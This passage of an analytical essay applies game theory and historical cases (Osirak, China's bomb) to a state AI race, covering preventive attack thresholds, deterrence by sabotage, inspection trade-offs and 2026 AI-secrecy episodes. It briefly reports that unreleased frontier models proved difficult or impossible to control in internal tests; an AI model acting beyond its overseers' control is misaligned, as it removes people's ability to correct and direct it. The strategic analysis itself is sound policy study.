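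The early years of the missile race fit the argument about doubt well, because the Americans were arming against Soviet missiles that mostly didn't exist. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. But the Americans kept building after they learned in 1961 that they were ahead. In a pure assurance game, this news should have slowed them down.

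Doubt did much to start the American missile build-up. A frightened government might have continued it because missiles take years to build, the Soviet Union could still catch up, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 gave Americans new grounds for distrust. But money and politics also helped to keep it going. The Air Force, which wanted the most missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. It would also have been awkward for Kennedy to cancel missiles after campaigning on the missile gap.

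### Profit and ambition

Some people think money and politics can explain the AI race without fear. Companies hope to make huge profits, and leaders want the prestige of winning. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world economy. They also mention that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pushed its AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. Competition with OpenAI can motivate Google's engineers to work those hours even if they aren't thinking about China.

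Talk of foreign rivals can also serve a company's interests. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg may well believe this, but Meta would benefit from such policies either way. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American fears of losing such a race are exaggerated, but they can still drive policy.

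The objection is serious, but profit and fear can work together. Baliga and Sjöström point out that their model works the same way if states differ in what they privately gain from building rather than in what it costs them. Profit and ambition could motivate the 1% who would build regardless of what others do, and fear could then lead everyone else to build. Such a race would need greed to start, even though greed would motivate very few of the states in it.

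Some evidence could show whether fear or ambition matters more. A frightened government should slow down if it can verify that its rival has stopped, while an ambitious one should keep going. A frightened government should also relax as its lead grows, although one that fears a decisive advantage may think no lead is large enough. Spending is also evidence. A government worried about a rival's AI would spend heavily on protecting its power grid and missile command systems, even though this earns nobody much profit. If it spent almost everything on building a more capable model, fear would be a less convincing explanation.

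The best way to judge companies' motives is to look at how they compete at home. If American firms race one another just as hard in markets where no Chinese firm competes, they would probably keep racing if the Chinese programme disappeared. Their government might still decline to restrain them out of fear. China could test this by offering a limit that both sides could verify and that would cost both countries' companies a lot of money. A government that was mainly afraid would have good reason to accept.

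## How doubt creates pressure to attack first

Instead of racing, B could try to stop A by sabotaging its AI programme or bombing its data centres. If A is harmless, B would be risking war to destroy a system that posed no threat. B's leaders might still do it, even if they only want safety, because A cannot guarantee that it will stay harmless once it is stronger, and because each side may fear that the other will strike first.

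### Promises that a stronger A could break

War is destructive, so some peaceful division of whatever A and B are quarrelling over should suit both better than fighting. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why states may fail to agree on one even when neither has any secrets. A state that is getting stronger has to promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise once it has that strength.

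Suppose A and B share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of them, leaving the winner with 80 a year. If they fight now, each has a 50% chance of winning and so expects 40 a year. Both would prefer a peaceful split of 55 for A and 45 for B. But next year, A's AI will raise its chance of winning to 90%. A could then expect 72 from a war and would accept nothing less, leaving B at most 28, so B does better by fighting now. A could promise today to leave B its 45 permanently, but both know that A will have reason to break that promise next year. A could also give B the whole 100 this year, which is 60 more than B expects from war, but B would then get at least 12 a year less than it expects from war, so the extra 60 would make up the difference for five years at most.

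If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 70%, A could expect 56 from a war next year, so a peaceful deal could leave B up to 44, more than the 40 it expects from fighting now. In Powell's model, war comes when the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the two states would save by staying at peace. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, assumes that countries would need more than a few years to work very advanced AI into their economies and armed forces. If he is right, A's power would rise more slowly and a deal would be easier.

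Some deals would themselves shift power. If B gave up some of its AI chips to keep the peace, it would be weaker in the next negotiation. Powell shows that states can accept a series of small losses like this, but may fight over a single concession that greatly shifts power, such as a mountain pass. Giving up the chips it needs to keep up with A might be such a concession for B.

The rising state in Powell's model always takes what it can get, which a security-seeking A would not do. If B could be sure that A sought only security, now and later, A's growing strength would not be a reason for war. Because B cannot be sure, it treats A like the rising state in the model.

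### The game with a hidden type

Patell and Guest put this doubt into a game between a State A and a State B, in which A will get a decisive strategic advantage unless B stops it. It has four steps:

1. Chance makes A either restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, but B knows only the odds.
2. A can send a signal of restraint, for example a pledge that would cost it an amount *m* to break.
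3. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side *c* and ends the game.
4. If B holds off, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A gains *V* by doing so, minus *m* if it breaks a pledge. A restrained A gains nothing. B loses *L*, which is more than *c*. If A leaves B alone, both get zero.

Suppose B loses 20 (*c*) by attacking first and 100 (*L*) if A attacks it, while an aggressive A gains 60 (*V*) by attacking. Without a signal from A, B attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance that A is aggressive. If A would lose 40 by breaking a pledge not to attack, the pledge doesn't help, because an aggressive A would still gain 20 overall. If A would lose 80, even an aggressive A will leave B alone, so B can safely hold off.

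B learns nothing about A from this pledge, since both types would make it. Patell and Guest show that a restrained A usually can't prove it is restrained, because an aggressive A would rather copy its signal than fight a war. The exception is when an aggressive A is so afraid of rivals catching up that it would rather fight immediately than accept constraints on its actions.

In this game, B cannot learn whether A is aggressive or restrained from a sacrifice that A makes regardless of what it does later, such as scrapping a weapon. An aggressive A is waiting for a huge prize, so it gains even more from avoiding war than a restrained A does and will sacrifice at least as much to look peaceful. The same problem applies to the kind of concession Gorbachev made, which Kydd found so convincing.

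Even after A makes a strong pledge, B attacks if it believes the chance that A will become aggressive enough to break that pledge is greater than *c*/*L*, which is again 20%.

### The attack threshold

In that game, a preventive war always removes the danger. A real attack might fail and leave B facing the same danger after paying for a war. B's *fear* is again its estimate of the chance of being dominated or ruined. By waiting, B expects to lose

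fear × loss

By attacking, it expects to lose

cost + (1 − chance of success) × fear × loss

Attacking is therefore better when

fear > cost / (chance of success × loss)

With a cost of 20, a 0.8 chance of success and a loss of 100, the threshold is 20 / 80 = 0.25.

The wary B described earlier had a fear of 0.24, which combined its doubts about A's AI and A's aims. It expects to lose 24 by waiting and 24.8 by attacking, so it narrowly prefers to wait. Now suppose A elects a harsher government, and B raises the chance that A would use an aligned AI to dominate it from 0.5 to 0.6. B's fear rises to 0.272. It now expects to lose 27.2 by waiting and about 25.4 by attacking, so it attacks. The same happens if B instead raises its estimate of the chance that A's AI is misaligned from 0.2 to 0.36, perhaps after a rumour of an accident in one of A's laboratories, even if the AI is in fact safe.

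Governments cannot measure their fear precisely, so when B is close to the threshold for attacking first, its decision might depend on its leaders' temperament or on who spoke last at the meeting.

A cost of 20 might be reasonable for a limited strike if A didn't retaliate. If A had nuclear weapons and B put the cost of the likely war at 90, the threshold would be 1.125. Since a probability can't be higher than 1, the attack wouldn't be justified however much B feared A.

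### A closing window

Suppose A is moving its best computers underground, so that an attack next year would have only a 0.4 chance of success. The threshold next year would then be 20 / 40 = 0.5. With a fear of 0.272, B would attack this year, but if it waited until next year, it would no longer attack and would have to accept the danger.

The usual argument for waiting is that B might learn something. Imagine that inspectors could tell B next year, with certainty, whether A was going to dominate or ruin it. There is a 27.2% chance of bad news, in which case B would make a late attack and expect to lose 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80. Otherwise it would lose nothing. The expected loss from waiting is

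0.272 × 80 ≈ 21.8

which is less than the 25.4 from attacking now. B should wait, even though a later attack would be only half as likely to work.

But if the inspection is as weak as the audit described earlier, a dangerous A passes 90% of the time and a harmless one 99%. B's expected loss from waiting is then about 26.8, so attacking now is better. B attacks a possibly harmless A because B would learn almost nothing from next year's inspection.

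Without a good inspection, B loses one important reason to wait, but it could still learn other things by waiting. B's fear depends partly on how likely AI is to make domination possible and how likely A is to achieve it, and it might see A's progress stall without inspecting any models. B's own scientists might also find a defence.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A's leaders can work this out too. If they expect B to bomb their data centres, they have a reason to destroy B's bombers first. B may foresee this and attack sooner. The danger is then preemptive rather than preventive war.

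Schelling (1958) analysed this kind of fear in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, using the example of an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each might because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling found that such fears don't necessarily build on one another. In the version of his model printed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), each side gets 1 from peace, 0.5 from a successful surprise attack, −0.5 from suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each also has a fixed chance of attacking through madness or by mistake, and both sides know these chances. If the chance is 20% for each, a player expects 0.64 from choosing peace and 0.4 from attacking, so both choose peace. If the chance is above 50% for even one of them, both attack. Whether anyone chooses to attack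 depends on these fixed chances, and fear of the other side's fear adds nothing.

This result differs from the arms race in which a 1% doubt spread until everyone built the weapon, because states in that model could only guess at each other's private costs, while Schelling's players know the risks exactly. He made the risks known so that he wouldn't have to specify what each player guessed about them, what each guessed about the other's guesses, and so on. With AI systems that nobody can verify, A and B would have to make those guesses, and they might disagree widely about the chance that A's AI will do something nobody ordered.

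Schelling also described two ways that each side's fear can increase the other's. The first is through nervousness. If a frightened householder is more likely to fire by accident, the burglar has more reason to be frightened and becomes more likely to fire by accident too. The second can affect even calm governments. A warning system can mistake an enemy aircraft for a seagull, or a seagull for an enemy aircraft. A government that becomes more afraid of a surprise attack will make its system more sensitive, which increases the risk of a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and makes its own system more sensitive.

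Each side's fear of the other could turn a small risk of attack into a much larger one. Suppose that in a crisis, each side has a 2% chance of attacking by mistake, plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. The risk would settle at 4% for each. If each side instead added nine-tenths of the other's risk, it would settle at 20%. With AI, warning systems might have to distinguish an ordinary network failure from the first minutes of a cyberattack, with little time to check.

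Schelling proposed that a state make itself visibly less able to attack by surprise, even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A could follow this advice by helping B protect its missile command network. If B were less afraid of a sudden attack, A would have less to fear from B's false alarms.

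Powell traces preemptive war, like preventive war, to states' inability to bind themselves to keep promises, because a state that decides to talk gives the other side a chance to strike first. In an example like his, A and B are again equally strong, and war destroys a fifth of benefits worth 100. If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60%, each expects 48 from striking first, so both would do better with an even split. At 65%, each expects 52, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

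### Threatening to disable a rival's AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn the temptation to attack into a deterrent. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state considering whether to seek world domination through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, and so would not try. The rivals might begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if all else failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already more or less in this position, because large AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to defend.

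Hendrycks and colleagues consider both aligned and misaligned projects a threat to a rival's survival, so an aligned project is as much a target as a misaligned one. In the earlier example, proof that A's AI was aligned would lower B's fear from 0.272 to 0.24, just low enough that B would not attack A's data centres. But if B put the chance that A would use an aligned AI to dominate it at 0.65, its fear after seeing the proof would be 0.26, and it would attack even though it knew the AI was aligned.

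The proposal is attractive to two states that cannot trust each other, because neither has to believe the other's promises. It also fits an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They think a state usually won't begin a build-up if it knows its rival will notice and attack, so preventive wars tend to come from build-ups that rivals can't see clearly. One of their examples is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

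For the threat to work, A must know what would provoke B. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to spell out how they would respond to different steps. They also recommend inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake, and building data centres far from cities. States would also agree not to put data centres out of reach of attack, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. It would still be hard to say when a better commercial model becomes a bid for dominance, and A would probably draw that line much later than B.

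Sabotage could also create the danger it was meant to prevent. If B secretly interfered with the training of an aligned AI, it might produce an AI that was less reliable but still powerful. Any attack risks a wider war that neither government fully controls. A government that gets away with one attack has little reason to think attacking is safe, and Schelling compares its position to that of someone who has survived a round of Russian roulette.

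Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, rejects threats of preventive war in favour of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* raises a different problem with such threats. Both the state making them and the state receiving them may have to believe in superintelligence. IAPS expects China to follow American AI closely, but notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that present methods will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect a decisive breakthrough has little reason to risk a war to stop one.

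### Why preventive war may still be unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude that a preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at one end of the range of opinion on the subject and the work of Hendrycks and colleagues at the other.

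The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in a version of the study called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*: the kind of shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. These correspond fairly closely to the terms in the attack threshold. The expected shift affects both the loss and the fear, and a belief that conflict is inevitable raises the fear further.

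According to the study, preventive attacks are most likely when a state expects a large shift in power to leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and believes the benefits of preventing this by force would outweigh the losses. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A government that doubts any one of these things could decide against an attack. If a government had an independent 50% chance of holding each of four such beliefs, it would hold all four about 6% of the time. In practice the beliefs tend to go together, so the figure would be higher.

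Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The threshold may explain why, since a state that already had AGI might have better means of attack and less fear of retaliation, making an attack more likely to succeed and less harmful to itself. In the base case, then, A might also strike first. If A is ahead and trusts its own AI but not B's, it might attack B's programme in the sincere belief that it was preventing a disaster.

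Mueller describes three strategies that a state that is ahead could use to discourage an attack. Denial makes an attack less likely to work, punishment increases the harm the attacker would suffer, and reassurance makes the future without an attack look less frightening. The table uses invented figures to apply each strategy to state B, with a fear of 0.272 and a threshold of 0.25.

| A's strategy | What changes | B's fear | B's threshold |
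|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.272 | 0.25 |
| Denial | Chance of success falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.40 |
| Punishment | Cost rises from 20 to 40 | 0.272 | 0.50 |
| Reassurance | Chance that A would dominate falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.25 |

Any of these would be enough to stop the attack, but each has problems. For denial, A would have to protect chip factories, power stations, software and staff, and B could attack whichever was least protected. A would pay for all this in advance, and the precautions might slow its AI work. If the protection took years to build, B would also have a limited time to attack before it was finished. Partly for this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying data centres, while Mueller recommends reducing obvious weaknesses. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,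 2026) again favours making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

The threat of punishment works best against large attacks. B could hardly bomb A's data centres without A knowing who did it, and B would have to weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter because A can't retaliate until it knows whom to blame. B may also lose very little by trying them, and Mueller notes that a state has little reason not to try such an attack even if it will probably fail. If B would lose only 1 by attempting covert sabotage, and the sabotage had a 10% chance of ending the danger, the threshold would be 0.1. With a fear of 0.24, B would attempt sabotage but not bombing. It is therefore quite possible that Burdette and Demelash are right about war and Hendrycks and colleagues are right about sabotage.

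Reassurance addresses the fear directly, but reputations change slowly, and B will trust A's actions more than its statements. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. The strategies can also conflict. A can't make its data centres both well protected and vulnerable enough to reassure B, and forces that can punish B can also attack it. Mueller therefore favours measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing cyberattacks.

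He also points out that China might prefer to let an American AI project continue rather than stop it. China could let the Americans do the expensive research, steal or copy the results, and expect to make better use of them. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AI built by a private company.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, the United States knew that China was trying to build an atomic bomb and considered stopping it by force. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as an example of how fear of a rising rival can make leaders consider extreme measures. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson (2000) reconstruct the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*.

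In January 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear bomb might be intolerable. Mao Zedong had alarmed even his Soviet allies by talking calmly about how many people would survive a nuclear war. In July, Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. American officials also studied air strikes and covert sabotage.

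Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would do little to change the balance of power, since the United States would remain far stronger. In April 1964 he added that American intelligence might not have found all the important sites, so even a successful attack might not prevent a test. In terms of the threshold, he thought the loss from a Chinese bomb was smaller than Kennedy feared and the chance of a successful attack lower, while the political and military harm from attacking would be great. On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested one on 16 October.

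Johnson was right to worry about the intelligence. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An attack aimed mainly at plutonium production could have missed the material for the first bomb.

The worst American fears did not come true. On the day of the test, China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it kept a small arsenal for decades. Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after the test. Nobody in 1964 could have verified that China would act this way, and a planner who assumed the worst about Mao would have attacked. But waiting was easier for the United States than it would be for B, because the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and was going to stay ahead, whereas B might be facing a rival that could dominate it permanently.

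### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons for attacking Israel. He also thought he was running out of time, because bombing the reactor once it was running might spread radioactive material over Baghdad. An election was three weeks away, and Begin doubted that his opponents would order the attack if they won.

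Begin had good reason to be suspicious of Saddam Hussein's aims. Using captured Iraqi records, Hal Brands and David Palkki show in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011) that Saddam hoped nuclear weapons would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel without fear of an Israeli nuclear attack. The Osirak reactor was a less obvious threat. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that it was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and that French technicians and international inspectors would have made secret production difficult. She also finds that Iraq's weapons effort before the raid was unfocused and lacked firm political backing.

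After the raid, Saddam ordered a secret programme to enrich uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said in 2003 that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000 and spending from $400 million to $10 billion. Other Iraqi scientists have disputed parts of his story, so these numbers may be too high. But Braut-Hegghammer also concludes that the attack made Iraq's leaders much more committed to getting a bomb. By the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to make one.

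The attack's defenders reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 because enriching uranium was slow and difficult. Without the raid, they argue, Saddam might have had nuclear weapons when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. There is fairly strong evidence that the raid made Iraq try harder, but much weaker evidence on whether it sped up or delayed an Iraqi bomb, because we can't observe what Iraq would have done otherwise.

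The raid also exposes a weakness in the attack threshold, which treats a failed attack as leaving the danger unchanged. Suppose that a failed attack would double B's fear from 0.272 to 0.544, because A would carry on in secret and now want revenge. B's expected loss from attacking would be

20 + 0.2 × 54.4 ≈ 30.9

which is more than the 27.2 it expects to lose by waiting. Israel destroyed its target completely, but Iraq kept its scientists and found another way to pursue a bomb. An attack on A's data centres would probably leave A with its engineers, its methods and copies of its models.

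## Why states hide their AI and how hiding feeds fear

After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq pursued a bomb at sites that were harder to hit from the air. Saddam Hussein had something to hide, but a state with a harmless AI programme could draw the same lesson from the raid and hide it too. When A keeps its AI secret, B will want to know why but can infer little from the secrecy itself.

### Innocent reasons for secrecy

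State A would lose much of its lead if State B learned how A's engineers gained it. A training method may fit in a few pages, and a rival who reads them can skip years of experiments. Much of the secrecy around these methods is commercial, but a company that hides its methods from domestic competitors also hides them from State B.

Theft is a bigger worry, because a stolen copy of a model works as well as the original. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work, and that the thieves might use it more recklessly. Companies that can't reliably prevent theft have good reason to hide which of their work is worth stealing.

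Secrecy also protects against attack, and Mueller's strategy of denial includes hiding AI facilities. A state can't easily hide a large data centre from satellites, but it can hide which data centre is training the important model and where copies of it are kept.

Finally, some discoveries are dangerous to publish. If A's AI finds a flaw in hospital software, announcing it would help criminals exploit it before hospitals could fix it. Security researchers normally tell the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public. A careful government might therefore hide more of what its AI finds than a careless one.

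### Inspection can help an attacker

Building weapons is wasteful if a rival builds them too, so states should often prefer an agreement not to build them. Yet such agreements are historically very rare. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to monitoring. An agreement needs enough inspection to assure each side that the other is complying, but that much inspection may threaten the security of the state that allows it. The Belfer Center's seminar summary, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that information that helps to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets.

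Suppose B will sign an agreement only if its inspectors can visit at least half of A's data centres, because otherwise they would probably miss a secret build-up. A's generals think that if B knew the layout of more than a third of the centres, it could cripple A's programme in one night. No level of inspection is then acceptable to both states, even though both want an agreement. If A built enough spare capacity to reveal two-thirds safely, both could accept any level between a half and two-thirds. In their appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides may arm, as A and B can.

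The Soviet Union faced this problem in 1955, when President Eisenhower proposed that each superpower let the other's aircraft photograph its territory. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. The Soviet Union had few bombers that could reach America, and the photographs would have shown the American air force how few there were and where to find them.

AI makes the trade-off worse. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are closely mixed and often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a state's military and economic secrets. To confirm that A isn't using its AI to plan an attack on B, they might have to read the questions A's armed forces ask the AI.

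An inspection could even cause an attack. The wary B of the last section had a fear of 0.24 and an attack threshold of 0.25, so it waited. Suppose A admits B's inspectors, and what they learn about power lines and backup sites raises an attack's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9. B's threshold then falls to 20 / 90, or about 0.22. If the inspection is the weak audit described earlier, a pass lowers B's fear only to 0.237, which is above the new threshold, so B attacks even though A's AI passed. Perfect proof of alignment would have lowered B's fear to 0.20, and B would have kept waiting.

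### What a rival can learn from silence

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Paul Milgrom argues that silence is revealing when sellers can prove the quality of their goods at no cost. Sellers with the best goods will prove it. Buyers will then assume that anyone who keeps quiet has something worse, so sellers with the next best goods will prove their quality too, and so on until only the worst are silent. If AI worked this way, B could conclude from A's silence that A had something bad to hide.

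But A has no cheap way to prove that its AI is aligned, and openness could cost it stolen methods and exposed targets. When disclosure is expensive, sellers with good products keep quiet as well. Suppose B starts with a 20% doubt about A, and thinks that a dangerous A would hide its AI 95% of the time and a harmless A 90% of the time. After seeing A hide it, B's doubt is

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 21%

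B has learned almost nothing from A's silence. If openness became safe enough that a harmless A would hide its AI only 40% of the time, silence would raise B's doubt to about 37%. Safer ways to be open would therefore make silence more informative, but they would also cast more suspicion on a harmless state that still had a good reason to hide.

A's silence can frighten B even if it reveals nothing about A's aims, because it leaves B unsure how strong A is. Suppose A would need a 24-month lead to dominate B. The table gives the chance that A's lead is more than 24 months, assuming that B's errors follow a normal distribution. B's best guess is that A is 6 months ahead in the first row and 30 months ahead in the second.

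| B's best guess of A's lead | Typical error of 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.1% | 7% | 16% |
| 30 months | 84% | 69% | 63% |

When A is only slightly ahead, secrecy can turn B's negligible fear into a serious one without changing B's best guess of A's lead, but when A is far ahead, secrecy makes B less afraid. A state with a small lead therefore has more to gain from letting its rival measure that lead than a state with a large one does, if it can do so without losing the lead.

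### Models that stay inside the company

B can learn a lot about a model by using it, but only if A's companies release it. By late 2026, the strongest American models were unreleased. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

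OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it was also responsible for how it used its own models.

Outsiders do get glimpses of hidden models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. A foreign government could tell from this that the model was extraordinarily good at mathematics, but not how good it was at finding submarines.

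A company that withholds a model because it is unsafe may be acting responsibly, but rival states see a lead they can't inspect. Even if foreign officials believe the company, they have to worry about a powerful AI that its own makers can't control, and if they don't, they may suspect that the company's government is keeping the model for itself.

### The cryptography disclosures of 2026

Computers protect messages with mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. Quantum computers may one day solve such problems, so NIST, the American standards institute, has published "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. AI became another reason to switch to these standards in 2026.

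*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and the Trump administration had been privately discussing the risk to encryption since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They hadn't broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did.

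*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times account that the NSA made the request only weeks before December. According to that account, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together posed "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither announcement named the affected methods.

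The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Britain's cyber security agency, which the NSA had briefed, gave outsiders a little more information. Its chief technical officer confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

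On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They also said that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that both companies would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They announced no pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

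### What a foreign government could infer

By 6 December, a foreign government could be fairly sure that unreleased American models had found real weaknesses in cryptography then in use. Two competing companies had reported this, and a British agency with its own experts had confirmed it. The foreign government also knew that it should respond by adopting the new standards.

In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, NIST advised people to stop using a random number generator from its own standards because cryptographers suspected that the NSA had built a back door into it. A suspicious government might therefore hesitate to adopt the post-quantum methods that the NSA recommended, fearing that the NSA could already break them. This seems unlikely, since cryptographers from many countries designed and attacked the methods in an open competition, and the NSA was telling America's own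 most sensitive networks to adopt them.

The government could not tell which methods were weak, how much computing power an attack would take, or what else the models had found. Above all, it could not tell what the NSA had done with the discoveries before December. The agency might have spent the time preparing a safe announcement, or it might have been reading foreign messages. The NSA had itself warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decode later. The NSA could do the same, and changing the standards would not protect messages it had already recorded.

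The warning is still some evidence of defensive aims, because a government that cared only about reading other people's messages would have kept quiet as long as it could. But the United States relies on the same cryptography, and two companies already knew about the weaknesses, so even a government eager to spy might have warned people.

The disclosure could also have made foreign officials more suspicious in general, because it showed that the US government and its AI companies could keep a major discovery secret for weeks or months. VandeHei added that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had rejected or pulled back several of them. An official who had wrongly taken the quiet summer of 2026 as a sign that nothing was happening would be less likely to interpret silence that way again.

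Secrecy may not have kept the methods from others for long. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report of 30 November in which researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 security flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. These were not the flaws that the American companies found, but they show that researchers outside American laboratories were also using AI to look for security flaws.

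### Does secrecy make an attack more likely?

In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence arrives. During this period, states don't know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them, and the longer it lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge one another. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises. She recommends moving quickly and visibly. She also hopes that advanced AI, once it arrives, will calm crises by helping leaders predict how others would react.

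Moving faster could lower the total risk of war by shortening the ambiguous period. If that period lasted 20 years and carried a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk would be about 33%. If it lasted three years at the same yearly risk, the total would be about 6%. But a faster race might be more dangerous each year, and at about 13% a year, three years would be as risky as the 20. Brundage's chapter gives reason to expect some increase, because he thinks competitive pressure already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

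Kreps's argument also assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, though not the models themselves. Progress in 2026 was fast, but companies kept their strongest models to themselves. The ambiguity might also continue after the technology arrives. In the base case, A and B already have powerful AI and still have doubts about alignment and intentions.

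Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable dangerous AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that such threats work only if each state can see how far the other has got. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American ones.

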